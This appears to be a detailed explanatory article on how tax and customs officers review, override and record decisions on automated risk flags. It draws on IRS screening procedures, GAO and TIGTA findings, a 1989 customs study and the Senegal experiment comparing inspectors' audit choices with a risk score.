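# Human review of automated flags in tax and customs enforcement: overrides, feedback to models and automation bias

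## From risk score to case: where officers decide

Tax authorities rely mostly on what people and firms report about themselves, and customs authorities charge duty on what importers declare. Both check only a small part of these reports, through audits of tax returns (which the US Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, also calls examinations) and inspections of shipments. Computers do much of the initial sorting. A model or rule raises a *flag*, a signal that a return, firm or shipment deserves an officer's attention, and an officer decides whether to open a case.

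Staff numbers limit how many returns a tax agency can audit. In an older edition of its staff manual, the IRS (2007) explained that limited resources allow it to examine only a small percentage of returns. It said its main aim in choosing them was to achieve the highest degree of voluntary compliance, which is broader than collecting money from the people it audits. A staff shortage can also make a model useless. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, an IRS official says the agency may no longer deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme may have nobody left to do the audits.

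Mittra, Siwale and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, borrow a standard economic model of evasion to split an evader's chance of conviction into three factors:

chance of conviction = chance of selection × chance of detection once selected × chance of conviction once detected

They expect AI to raise the first factor through better selection and the second through faster matching of evidence. Officers affect all three factors. If a model doubles an evader's chance of selection, but officers detect evasion half as often because the cases are unfamiliar, the product does not change.

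### How a machine ranks cases

The simplest flags come from rules written by people. Mittra and colleagues cite a missing taxpayer number and a declared amount that does not match the payment slip. Such a rule either fires or does not, so it doesn't help an office with a thousand flagged returns and time for fifty choose which ones to review.

A *risk score* is the number by which a model ranks cases for likely error, fraud or recoverable tax. The best-known example is the IRS's Discriminant Function System (DIF), which rates each return's potential for change based on past experience with similar returns, according to the IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process*. A companion score rates the potential for unreported income. Discriminant analysis, the statistical technique that gives DIF its name, finds the weighted combination of entries that best separates two groups, such as past returns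 whose tax changed on audit and those whose tax did not.

Machine-learning models also learn from past cases, but they can pick up patterns that a single weighted sum would miss. Random forests, a common type, combine the predictions of many small decision trees, and researchers have used them to find the traits of fraudulent firms. Authorities also feed such models data from beyond the return itself. Mondal (2026), in *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance*, describes India's tax department combining AI with information from several government databases to find anomalies.

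Whatever the technique, the ranking depends on what the authority set the model to predict. For example, one return might have a 90% chance of a $100 error and another a 20% chance of a $10,000 error. Ranking by the chance of an error puts the first return on top, while ranking by expected money puts the second on top, at $2,000 against $90. An officer who sees only a score cannot tell which of these it measures.

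### How widely authorities use AI

Most large tax authorities now use AI in some part of their work, though the figures depend on which authorities a survey covers and what it counts as use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts a Forum on Tax Administration with more than 50 member countries. According to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), over 90% of them had implemented AI or were doing so in 2023, up from over 40% in 2018. *AI is already here*, from the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), reports that about 69% of the authorities in the OECD's 2025 survey already used AI and another 24% were still putting it in place.

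The share is lower in the OECD's wider inventory of tax technology, which covers 108 administrations according to Stenbøg's *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (2026). Only 48.5% of administrations in the inventory report using AI, according to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*. The same report includes the centre's own survey with the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators, in which 80% of tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so. The 80% figure deserves less weight because, of the 46 administrations that received the questionnaire, only 10 completed it and 25 answered in part. Mittra and colleagues call the results "indicative rather than representative".

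Tax administrations use AI mainly for enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 79% of the member countries using AI in tax administration applied it to enforcement and compliance. Customs has no comparable adoption rate, though the World Customs Organization's *Smart Customs Project releases a detailed Report on the Adoption of AI/ML* (2025) places AI and machine learning among the three technologies that most interest its members.

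GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of that rise reflects late recording, because the IRS started only 84 of the 126 after mid-2022. The other 42 were already under way when it listed 10, so the real growth looks closer to threefold than twelvefold. Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The public list is shorter because agencies may withhold sensitive and research projects. FedScoop found 61 IRS entries in the Treasury's January 2026 inventory, up from 49 a year earlier. In late September, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* on a review that found "hundreds of uses", some of which the IRS had not yet assessed for risk.

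### A tax return from filing to closure

Suppose a self-employed plumber in the United States files a return claiming vehicle costs equal to half her income, and the return gets a high risk score.

Officers can first act at screening. IRS staff called classifiers look through the highest-scoring returns, select some for audit and mark the items most likely to need review. The general term for this role is *screening officer*. The officer may notice that the plumber works in a thinly populated county where long drives are normal, and drop the return. This is a *downward override*, a decision to drop or downgrade a case that the model flagged. An *upward override* is a decision to audit or inspect a case that the model did not flag, perhaps because an officer recognises a scheme too new to appear in the model's data. IRS managers review classifiers' decisions to check their quality.

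If the return is still flagged after screening, someone has to open the case, and many flags stall at this point. An *unworked flag* is a flagged case that an officer receives but never audits or inspects. As with a downward override, nobody examines the return, but the officer has made no judgement about the taxpayer. An authority that records both as "not examined" cannot tell which flags its officers thought weak and which they had no time for.

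The next decision is the scope of the audit. The examiner can write to the plumber for her mileage log or go through her books in person. *The Correspondence Audit Selection Process Could Be Strengthened* (2024), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes audits by letter as generally less intrusive and more automated, with examiners trained for less complex issues. Scope limits what the examiner can find. If the plumber's mileage is honest but she left cash jobs off the return, an examiner who asks only for the log will close the case with no change.

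The examiner then accepts the return or proposes a different amount of tax. The plumber may agree or appeal, and an appeals officer can reduce or cancel the bill. The recorded outcome becomes a *label* when the authority uses it to train or test a model. What the label means depends on when the outcome was copied, because a figure copied on the day the examiner closed the file may be one that the appeals officer later rejected.

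### An import declaration from filing to closure

Customs makes the same decisions faster, and the risk system acts before any officer does. Best, Hayat and Dobermann (2026) describe the process in *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, the analysis plan for a trial. A trader expecting a shipment files a goods declaration, and the system assigns it a *channel*. Green declarations clear with no assessment, yellow ones get a document check by an officer, and red ones get the document check and a physical examination of the goods.

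The assessment officer mainly checks the declared price, the tariff code (which sets the duty rate) and the country of origin. In the Pakistani trial, a random group of officers also sees a second program's risk flags on all three, and its predictions of the unit price and the lost tax. The officer may accept the declaration or assess a higher duty, and the importer can dispute the assessment.

Customs officers override the system by changing a shipment's channel. Clearing a red shipment on documents alone is a downward override, and pulling a green container aside for opening is an upward one. Upward overrides take more initiative because green declarations don't normally reach an officer's desk. A customs flag also affects the trader immediately, since the goods wait while the officer works, whereas the plumber may not learn of her tax flag until a letter arrives.

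### A flag and an automated decision

When a model flags a plumber's tax return, the flag starts an inquiry but does not change what she owes. Only a later decision by an officer can do that. An automated decision, by contrast, changes her tax without an officer's involvement, as when a computer disallows her vehicle costs and issues a new bill.

Most enforcement models at the IRS belong on the inquiry side. GAO found that in most cases the AI gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an official reviews it and decides whether to pursue the audit or investigation. Mittra and colleagues recommend that all tax authorities treat audit flags this way, as recommendations that a person must verify. Apart from how the law draws it, the boundary between inquiry and decision is less clear in practice, because a flag that freezes a refund does harm before anyone has reviewed it, and an officer who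 approves every flag unread has in effect left the decision to the model.

### Hit rates and missed cases

How often a model's flags are right and how much non-compliance they catch are different measures, though they sound alike. The invented figures below describe 10,000 returns, of which 1,000 are non-compliant.

| | Non-compliant | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (rightly flagged) | 200 (false alarms) | 500 |
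| Not flagged | 700 (missed cases) | 8,800 (rightly left alone) | 9,500 |

The *hit rate* is the share of completed audits or inspections that find an error or fraud. If officers audit all 500 flagged returns and overlook nothing, they find 300 non-compliant returns (top row), a hit rate of 60%. The model misses 700 of the 1,000 non-compliant returns (left-hand column), or 70%. So a model can be right about most of the returns it flags and still miss most of the non-compliant ones. Statisticians call the share of flagged returns that are non-compliant *precision* (here 60%) and the share of non-compliant returns that are flagged *recall* (here 30%).

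The hit rate also depends on the officers. Suppose they have time for only 200 of the 500 flagged returns, choose well, and find errors in 160. The hit rate rises to 80% with the same model, but the number of errors found falls from 300 to 160. Many authorities instead track the *no-change rate*, the share of completed audits that leave the tax due unchanged. It is roughly 100% minus the hit rate, though an audit can find an error that doesn't affect the tax due.

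The International Growth Centre reports that a customs risk algorithm in Paraguay raised the hit rate, the share of inspected shipments found to be fraudulent, from 18% to 73%, with about 70% fewer full inspections. Where the old system found 18 frauds in 100 inspections, the algorithm would find about 22 in 30. The number of frauds found would rise by only about a fifth, although the hit rate quadrupled. Most of the gain goes to the traders whose 70 shipments would no longer need a full inspection.

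A real tax authority could not fill in the bottom row of the invented table. Nobody audits the returns that go unselected, so the authority would not know about the 700 missed cases. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcomes exist only for cases that someone chose to examine. It can lead to a *feedback loop*, in which a model's selections determine the data it next learns from. A model that never selects restaurants gets no evidence that restaurants evade tax, so it keeps passing them over. Even without a feedback loop, the data can run short. IRS officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff will mean fewer audits, and perhaps too few outcomes to retrain models reliably when tax law changes.

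The remedy is *exploration*, examining some cases at random, or because they are uncertain, to learn from them as well as to collect tax. In the Pakistani trial, Best and colleagues explore by taking a random sample of declarations that the existing system marked green or yellow, hiding the original channel, and sending them all through the red one. A declaration counts as truly high-risk for undervaluation if the officers' assessment raises the declared taxes by more than 2% and by more than 100,000 rupees. Policymakers chose those thresholds, and different ones would move declarations from one column of the table to the other.

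### When officers and scores disagree

Officers can misuse a score as well as misjudge a return. *Automation bias* means giving a system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. An officer shows it by pursuing the plumber because her score is high, even though the explanation for her mileage is already on file, or by accepting a doubtful return because nothing flagged it. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. *Selective adherence* means following the advice mainly when it matches a prior belief or stereotype. For example, an officer who distrusts tradespeople accepts the flag on the plumber and dismisses an equally strong one on a dentist.

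The override rate alone does not show how well officers review flags. An officer who accepts 95 flags in 100 may be deferring blindly, or may have read every file and found 95 flags justified. Interpreting the rate requires finding out whether the returns were correct, including those the officer dropped, for which the authority usually has no label.

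## Reviewing a flag and recording the decision

When a screening officer drops a flag, no audit follows, so the written record of the decision is often all that anyone can check later. How the officer reaches the decision therefore matters as much as how often the officer's decisions agree with the model. The procedure described here comes from the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), the part of its staff manual that covers choosing individuals and small businesses for field audits.

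### How an IRS classifier screens a return

Classifiers, who are experienced examiners, screen returns in descending order of DIF score. They may not later audit a return they have screened.

1. The classifier reads a cover sheet with the DIF score, the results of the taxpayer's two most recent audits, and warnings such as bankruptcy. If an audit of either of the two preceding tax years ended in no change, the classifier selects the return only if it raises different issues.
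2. The classifier reads the whole return to judge the taxpayer's overall finances, decide how large an item must be to matter, and see how the items relate. Where practical, this includes a comparison across three years.
3. The classifier compares the return with transcripts, which list what employers, banks and card processors reported paying the taxpayer.
4. The classifier looks for large, unusual or questionable items.
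5. The classifier either selects the return and notes the issues to audit, usually no more than three, or accepts it as filed and enters a reason code.
6. For a selected return, the classifier also chooses the grade of examiner, according to how complex the return is as a whole.

Size in step 4 is relative. A doubtful expense of $6,000 is significant among total expenses of $30,000, but ordinarily not among $300,000. A small item can also be significant if it does not fit the business. The IRS's example is a plumber who claims airplane expenses. For the plumber whose vehicle costs equal half her income, the costs are clearly large, but if her transcript shows that card processors reported paying her more than the income on her return, unreported income is probably the better issue to audit.

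The IRS tells classifiers to accept a return as filed, even when they see potential problems, if the likely adjustment would be too small to justify the work. Acceptance therefore does not mean that the classifier found the return correct.

A reviewer then rereads at least 10% of each classifier's returns, both selected and accepted, and discusses the results with the classifier. The accepted returns need this check more, since an audit will test the selected ones anyway. The reviewer has the same papers as the classifier, so rereading can catch an overlooked item or a skipped step, but not cash income missing from the records.

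Some returns get no human screening. The IRS says that an automated tool, such as Issue Recommender, should replace the human classifier "when appropriate". The examiner assigned to the audit may then be the first person to judge the flag.

### Where flagged returns drop out

In fiscal year 2013, the IRS selected for field audit about 5% of the individual returns that scored above its DIF cutoff, based on counts from GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015).

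| Stage | Returns | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scored above the cutoff | 1,552,714 | – |
| Reviewed by a classifier | 151,836 | 9.8% |
| Sent for assignment to an auditor | 138,886 | 91.5% |
| Selected for audit | 77,446 | 55.8% |

Classifiers removed fewer returns than any other stage. About 1.4 million high-scoring returns never reached a classifier, because the IRS reviews only enough to keep its auditors supplied. Classifiers removed roughly 8.5% of the returns they read, which is the downward override rate at this step. Of the returns they forwarded, 44% dropped out at the next stage, where field managers decide whether to assign, hold or discard each return.

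Most of those later losses probably had little to do with the quality of the flags. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) covers selected returns that the IRS closed without examining, which IRS staff call "surveyed" returns. In fiscal year 2016, revenue agents' offices closed 37,236 individual returns chosen by DIF score, and 11,212 of them (30%) went unexamined, down from 41% two years earlier. Nearly three-quarters of the unexamined returns (8,151) were "excess inventory", meaning returns with audit potential that nobody had time to start, so they were unworked flags rather than downward overrides.

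Where the taxpayer lived could also affect whether a return was audited. Some field managers told GAO that they had returns that deserved an audit but no auditor of the right grade nearby, or no travel money to send one. The IRS now tells classifiers to ignore local staffing and to mark such returns for remote examination.

### Eleven agents and the same 400 returns

An IRS experiment from 2002 shows how much a selection can depend on who reads the return, although its purpose was to test the formula that produces the companion score for unreported income. *Predictors of Unreported Income* (Cyr, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2002) describes how eleven experienced revenue agents each screened the same 400 returns, 50 from each of eight classes defined by the type and amount of income. In each class, 25 returns came from the top 2% of scores and 25 from the bottom 50%, shuffled together. The agents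 did not know the scores, and the organisers told them not to discuss the returns with one another.

In the first round, the agents had only printouts of three years' returns and marked whether each return deserved an examination for unreported income. In the second round, about a month later, they screened the same returns using files that also included the original returns where available, payers' reports, property and vehicle records, and reports of large cash transactions.

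The researchers counted a return as selected if at least six of the eleven agents chose it. The majority's choice matched the score on 300 of the 400 returns in the first round and 282 in the second, compared with about 200 expected by chance. Agreement varied a lot by class. For non-farm businesses in the first round, the majority selected all 75 high-scoring returns, but also 31 of the 75 low-scoring ones. For people with little or no business income, it selected only 28 of 75 high-scoring returns and none of the low-scoring ones. The agents seem to have found businesses suspicious in general, whereas the score ranks each return only against others in its class.

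Cyr and colleagues report selection counts for individual agents that differ widely, but they do not report how often any two agents agreed. Among 25 low-scoring returns from non-farm businesses with receipts between $25,000 and $100,000, one agent selected 21 in the first round and 15 in the second, while another selected 4 across both rounds. Among 25 high-scoring returns from smaller farms, one agent selected 3 in the first round and 23 in the second.

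Agents also changed their own minds. Of all the selections an agent made in either round, only 54% appeared in both. When returns that agents passed over are included, their answers matched about 74% of the time, compared with about 51% for random answers at the same selection rates. Some changes were reasonable responses to new evidence, such as payers' reports, which often settled an agent's doubts but gave some agents new ones. Other differences were a matter of interpretation. One agent took large expenses on a rental schedule for personal living costs, while another thought they might disguise unreported income.

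#### Officers' choices as a test of a formula

Cyr and colleagues call the score "a very effective operational workload selection system" because it matched the agents' decisions about two-thirds of the time. That conclusion depends on the agents being right, and no audit had yet checked them. The IRS had built the scoring formula from earlier research audits of 1988 returns, so it was judging a formula based on audit results against the agents' opinions, which are a weaker standard. If the IRS had adjusted the formula to agree with the agents more often, it would have reproduced their mistakes too.

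The sample also made agreement more likely, because it contained only the top 2% and the bottom half of scores. It left out the 48% in between, where an officer would presumably disagree with the formula most often.

The companion paper, the IRS's *Testing The UI-DIF Formulas* (2002), reports a much better match for the first round, 348 out of 400 returns. The analyst got this figure by setting a separate voting threshold for each class, from one vote to ten, choosing whichever best fitted the scores. This is partly circular because the scores helped define the standard used to validate them, so the majority-vote figure of 300 is fairer.

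The test still had some value, because new audits would have taken several years and the IRS wanted an answer within months. A formula that baffled experienced agents would have been a poor way to select audits, and this one passed that check, at least for businesses. The IRS began using the score in 2002, according to *Unreported Income Audit Selection Tool*. Cyr and colleagues recommended comparing its audit results with those of other selection methods. They also recommended studying screening itself, because the agents' choices had varied so much.

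### What inspectors' overrides found in US customs

GAO's *Customs Automation* (1989) does include results for US customs, broken down by who or what chose the shipment. The figures cover October 1987 to December 1988, when a computer system sorted more than seven million import declarations. The system recommended a physical inspection if a shipment matched written criteria or the importer was new to the port, and it also selected some shipments at random. Inspectors could override the system upward by adding shipments of their own choosing. In all, they inspected about 980,000 shipments.

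| Basis for inspection | Inspections | Share of all inspections | Share with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | 427,127 | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Inspector's override | 313,162 | 31.9% | 6.4% |
| First-time importer | 228,019 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| Random selection | 47,921 | 4.9% | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some shipments had more than one basis for inspection.

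Inspectors' own choices had a hit rate about one and a half times that of the criteria and more than three times that of random selection. This is decent evidence that inspectors knew something the criteria missed, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The system had prompted some of the overrides, for instance by alerting the inspector that an established importer was using a new manufacturer. Inspectors also searched some shipments more thoroughly than others, which made them more likely to find discrepancies in those shipments. The guideline for random selections and first-time importers was to examine up to 10% of the shipment unless something looked wrong, whereas a suspected commercial violation called for 10% to 100%.

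The ranking also reverses for serious cases. A discrepancy could be as minor as improperly marked goods, but Customs separately counted major commercial seizures, of goods worth more than $4,000. It attributed 867 to the criteria and 188 to inspectors' overrides, or about 20 and 6 per 10,000 inspections respectively. These rates are rough, because the seizure counts come from a different set of records and GAO verified neither set. Even so, an authority that judged overrides by hit rate alone would have favoured the inspectors, although the criteria had the higher rate of major seizures.

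Inspectors also made 208,914 downward overrides, on 3% of all declarations. No comparable result exists for these because of selective labels, and getting one would have required inspecting a sample of them despite the overrides.

### Choices in designing the review

IRS classifiers, the officers who screen returns, see the score before they read the return, which helps them focus on the strongest flags. But once an officer has seen the score, the officer's agreement is no longer independent evidence that the flag is good, and experiments on over-reliance suggest that some officers will defer to the score. Alternatively, an officer can record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then confirm or change that decision afterward. This takes longer, but it leaves two decisions on file, and the difference between them measures the score's influence.

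Hiding the score does little if the queue contains only high-scoring returns, because the officer can infer that each score is high. The 2002 test included low-scoring returns to prevent this, and an authority could do the same in a small part of its ordinary queue. Showing officers a broad score band may also work as well as showing the exact score. When TIGTA compared returns that the IRS had audited, those with the highest DIF scores did not necessarily yield more tax than those with lower scores in most classes. The IRS replied that its research audits support the DIF models and that it saw nothing to act on in these results.

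**Whether the officer sees the reasons.** An officer who knows why the system flagged a case can check that reason and reject it if it is out of date. The IRS warns classifiers, for example, that a bankruptcy warning on the cover sheet may refer to a case discharged seven years earlier. Without a stated reason, the officer has to search the whole file for what triggered the flag. GAO's *Customs' Entry Summary Selectivity System* reports that one problem with a US customs system from the early 1990s was that it did not identify why it had selected high-risk declarations for review. Brazil's customs system, by contrast, gives officers explanations with its flags.

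Showing officers the reasons for a flag may narrow their attention. The IRS tries to prevent this by telling classifiers to consider the whole return, not only the feature that triggered the flag. Reasons can also leak. The IRS restricted its unreported-income formulas to staff who needed to know them, presumably because taxpayers who learned what raises the score could avoid doing it. On balance, it seems best to show the reasons after a first reading, so that the officer reads with an open mind but can still check the reasons afterward.

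The plan for the 2002 test allowed one week for the first round of review, or about six minutes per return in a 40-hour week. The second round took about two and a half weeks, or roughly 14 minutes per return, but the agents also had to look for issues other than unreported income. With more time and evidence, the majority selected 162 returns instead of 182, though nobody knows whether the 162 were better choices.

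Even so, a simple calculation supports generous screening time. Field audits by the IRS's small-business division took an average of 22 staff hours in fiscal year 2014, according to GAO. Screening 100 returns at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, so preventing just over one unproductive audit makes up for that time. This calculation leaves out the tax lost when a classifier wrongly drops a return. The IRS reports that its own studies similarly found that gathering information before selection costs less than it saves on unproductive audits.

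The disagreement among the eleven agents supports using a second reader, at least in close cases. A second reader helps only if the authority also decides what happens when the two disagree. In the IRS class of people with incomes of $100,000 or more and little or no business income, at least one agent voted to select 36 of the 50 returns, but a majority voted to select only 7. With two readers, letting either select a return will produce many more audits than requiring both to agree.

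Having two people read every return would double the cost, and the IRS instead rereads a sample. The second reader should not see the first reader's decision until they have made their own, because otherwise the reread mostly measures whether they are willing to contradict a colleague.

In 1989, US customs let inspectors add an inspection on their own authority but required a supervisor's approval to cancel one. Inspectors could not cancel random selections at all. It makes sense to control cancellations more tightly, because inspectors soon find out if an added inspection was unnecessary but may never find out that a cancelled one was needed. A corrupt officer would also want to cancel inspections. Barring overrides of random selections keeps the sample random, so it can be used to estimate how much non-compliance there is.

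An extra audit burdens a taxpayer far more than an extra document check burdens a trader, so tax authorities have reason to control decisions to add audit work as well as decisions to drop it. IRS auditors need a manager's approval to extend an audit to another year or a related return, or to drop a return already assigned to them. However, GAO found that in some programmes a field manager could drop a return alone, and nobody reviewed the decision.

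### What the override record should hold

GAO examined how the IRS documented these decisions in 2014 and 2015 and found some records incomplete. A field manager could drop a return chosen by DIF score by stamping it, without giving a reason. Staff could drop surplus returns held electronically with no form, stamp or signature. GAO read the files of 30 dropped returns, and nine lacked either the decision or the reason for it. Of the 215 files of all kinds that GAO reviewed, 12 had the wrong code for how the IRS had found the return. The IRS had chosen three of those 12 returns for training auditors.

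Managers reviewed about 10% of screening decisions on returns chosen by DIF score or for research, but the IRS had no formal review of selections for audits by letter or of some referrals. GAO's samples were too small and varied to estimate rates for the whole IRS, and GAO was testing controls, not looking for unfair selections. The IRS agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and now requires classifiers to document a reason whether they select a return or accept it.

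A useful record lets someone reconstruct the decision years later. The invented entries below are for the plumber's return, which the classifier has dropped.

| Field | Example entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Score, cutoff and model version | 712; cutoff 600; version 3.1 | Later versions may score the same return differently |
| What the officer saw | Score after first reading; reasons shown | Separates independent decisions from prompted ones |
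| Direction | Downward | Allows separate counts of dropped and added cases |
| Reason code | Explained by evidence on file | Makes decisions countable |
| Free text | "Rural county; similar mileage three years running; card receipts match" | Lets a reviewer check the reasoning |
| Officer, approver and dates | Two staff numbers, two dates | Shows who decided and whether anyone else looked |
| Later outcome | Not examined | Stays open until an audit or appeal ends |

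The record should include the score for legal as well as statistical reasons. A 1998 law bars the IRS from examining a taxpayer's lifestyle for unreported income without "a reasonable indication" that such income is likely. The IRS thought that a high unreported-income score might count as such an indication, and advised its lawyers to prepare to defend that argument. The lawyers would struggle to make it for a particular taxpayer if the IRS had not kept the taxpayer's score.

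Reason codes need the most care. The IRS gives classifiers a short list of codes for returns accepted as filed, including no large, unusual or questionable items, no change in a prior year, too little time left under the statute, doubtful collection, service in a combat zone, trivial tax, and "other". Only some of these mean that the return looked sound. A taxpayer who cannot pay, for example, may still have evaded a lot of tax. A better list would group the codes by whether the officer doubted the flag, faced a legal or practical bar, or ran out of time. The IRS list has a code for resource problems, but classifiers are not allowed to use it, which at least prevents them from recording a lack of staff as a judgement about a return.

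Officers can use free text to record what the codes don't cover, such as a new scheme or a local price. In the 2002 test, it would also have shown that two agents agreed on the facts of a rental schedule and differed only in how they interpreted those facts. The IRS tells classifiers to write nothing that would be inappropriate to disclose to the taxpayer, and gives "possible personal expenses being deducted" as an example of an acceptable remark. The rule is sensible for any authority, because a remark that an officer would not want the taxpayer to read is often a poor reason for an audit.

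The outcome field should never be set to "correct" for a return that nobody examined. It also has to stay open for years. The IRS can select a return up to three years after filing, and field audits closed in fiscal year 2014 took an average of 310 days, not counting appeals. Yet reviewers assess a classifier's work on a form that the IRS keeps for only two years. An authority that wants to learn which officers' overrides were right should keep the override record at least until the last appeal has ended.

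## Deciding how much discretion officers should have over selection

Authorities differ widely in how much discretion they give officers over selection. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) cites 2011 figures for the United Kingdom, where officers chose 55% of cases at their discretion, 35% were selected by risk score and 10% at random. In the same comparison, Kenya uses risk scores for large taxpayers and leaves the rest to officers, Tanzania relies on risk scores alone, and Lesotho selects at random.

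Discretion lets officers use information that no database holds, for example that a restaurant reporting low sales has a queue outside every night. But officers can also be mistaken, lazy or corrupt. Two field experiments in Senegal had opposite results. Inspectors were better than a formula at choosing firms to audit, but officers were worse than a formula at valuing property.

### Inspectors against a risk score in Senegal

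Until 2017, inspectors at Senegal's tax administration, the DGID, chose all the firms they audited. Researchers then helped the DGID use a formula to select some of the firms. The latest results, in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), compare the half of the annual audit programme that inspectors chose with the half selected using a transparent risk score.

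The experiment covered both main kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team works at the firm's premises and can request information for up to 12 months. In a desk audit, one inspector reviews the firm's returns at the office, and the firm may never find out. Tax units proposed full audits and inspectors proposed their own desk audits, as usual. The researchers then added an equal number of firms, choosing those with the highest scores in each tax centre, and selected some more firms at random for desk audits. A DGID committee checked all the lists and removed a few state-owned companies and some recently audited firms. The 2019 programme included 1,298 firms in seven tax centres.

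The researchers wanted a score that inspectors could follow. They merged firms' tax returns with customs records, state payments to suppliers and, where available, firms' reports of sales to one another. They computed ten indicators from these data. Four were discrepancies within a firm's own data, such as declared turnover too low for its imports and state contracts. Six were anomalies relative to similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. Discrepancies carried more weight, because an anomaly may only reflect a bad year or poor management. A firm's score was the weighted total over four years, with recent years counting slightly more.

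Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits the algorithm had chosen than audits they had chosen themselves. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size, which has changed considerably between versions of the paper. The 2025 version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. An earlier abstract by Brockmeyer reported no real difference in the amount.

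| Version | Algorithm's cases compared with inspectors' own | Evasion detected in algorithm's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, partial data | 4 points less likely to start | Statistically equivalent |
| Interim abstract | Less likely to take place | Similar amount |
| 2025 | 18 points less likely to take place | 89% less |
| 2026 | 17 points less likely to take place | 47% less |

In 2022, the researchers called their results preliminary and planned to replace the outcome data with manually digitised records, which they considered more complete. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), later reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. They confirmed that the published numbers follow from the data and code, but did not test whether the audit records are complete, which was the weak point of the early versions. An authority elsewhere can reasonably conclude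 from Senegal that inspectors chose better, but should not plan around a 47% difference.

#### Why the inspectors did better

Firm size probably explains part of the gap between the inspectors' results and the algorithm's. In the 2022 data, the firms that inspectors chose had declared turnover about 53% higher on average than those the algorithm chose. Evasion was similar as a share of turnover, so it amounted to more money at the larger firms. The algorithm rated firms with low declared turnover as riskier, so it tended to select small ones. Multiplying risk by firm size might have closed some of the gap, but it would also have sent more audits to firms that already pay most of the tax.

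The data available on each firm also mattered. The score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion in firms with customs records or state payments on file, and less likely in firms without them. Only about 28% of taxpayers had such third-party data. These results are early too, but they make sense, because a score that compares sources is less informative when there is only one.

The DGID tested a simple formula, but Brockmeyer and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Their estimate comes from a simulation, because no inspector worked a list chosen by the machine-learning model. It fits an earlier finding by Bachas and colleagues, who tried a random forest while designing the score. The random forest predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators and was harder to interpret. The researchers attribute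 the inspectors' advantage to their expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

The experiment also tested whether better information would help inspectors. For a random sample of desk audits, they received a readable file of everything the merged database held on the firm. For another sample, they received a list of the three main risks identified by the score. This help was given regardless of who had chosen the firm. In the 2022 data, it made inspectors more likely to start an audit, but the audits found no more evasion. Perhaps the files saved inspectors some work on unfamiliar firms but contained little that they could not have found themselves.

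Selecting firms by algorithm had no effect on corruption, perhaps because the same inspectors still carried out the audits. An inspector who cannot choose the firm cannot sell a promise to leave it alone, but can take a bribe just as easily during the audit. Firms rated algorithm-selected audits less favourably than inspector-selected ones, according to the International Growth Centre.

### Unworked flags as unrecorded overrides

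Inspectors in Senegal could avoid one of the algorithm's cases without rejecting it, by leaving it at the bottom of the pile until the end of the year. They knew which cases they had not chosen because the spreadsheets marked them "New methods", although the label did not distinguish high-scoring firms from randomly selected ones. The researchers shuffled each inspector's list, and the Director General urged staff to work through it in order, but nobody could make them do so, and their pay and careers did not depend on it.

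An officer may leave a single flag unworked for lack of time, but hundreds of unworked flags can reveal a preference. If time were the only constraint, officers working through a shuffled list would leave their own cases and the algorithm's cases unopened at about the same rate. In Senegal the rates differed by 17 percentage points, and Brockmeyer found that the observable traits of the cases could not explain the difference. In aggregate, the inspectors were overriding the algorithm, but no file contained the reason or approver's name that a recorded downward override would include.

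Unworked flags also distort any comparison between officers and a model. Suppose inspectors audit 60 of the 100 cases they chose and 43 of the 100 the algorithm chose, and every audit finds 10 million francs. These figures are invented, apart from the 17-point gap in completion rates. The inspectors' list brings in 600 million francs and the algorithm's 430 million, 28% less, even though the two lists were equally good. A director who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had chosen worse cases.

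Looking only at completed audits creates a different problem, because inspectors decide which of the algorithm's cases to open. The completed audits may be the easiest or most promising ones, and inspectors may put less effort into cases they did not want. For these reasons, it is hard to judge the formula alone from the Senegal results. The results are a fair test of what happens when an authority gives inspectors a list and changes nothing else, which is how many authorities would introduce such a list.

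A small addition to the record described for screening decisions would catch this. The record should also show who or what selected each case, and include a reason code for any case still unopened at the end of the year. The authority can then compare the share of cases started across sources, offices and officers. The IRS's "excess inventory" category already separates lack of time from doubts about a return, but if officers choose the category themselves, the authority needs to check it against those shares. For example, if an office starts nine-tenths of the cases it selected but only half of those the model selected, lack of time does not fully explain the difference.

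Other authorities have similar trouble turning flags into results. A trial of bogus-firm detection in India also ran into limits on what auditors could follow up. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From Detection to Collection* (2026) describes a significant gap in Latin America and the Caribbean between what digital tools detect and what tax administrations collect. It attributes the gap mainly to weak enforcement, and warns that taxpayers adapt when enforcement isn't credible. A better model would do little for an authority with weak enforcement.

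### Rules against discretion in valuing property

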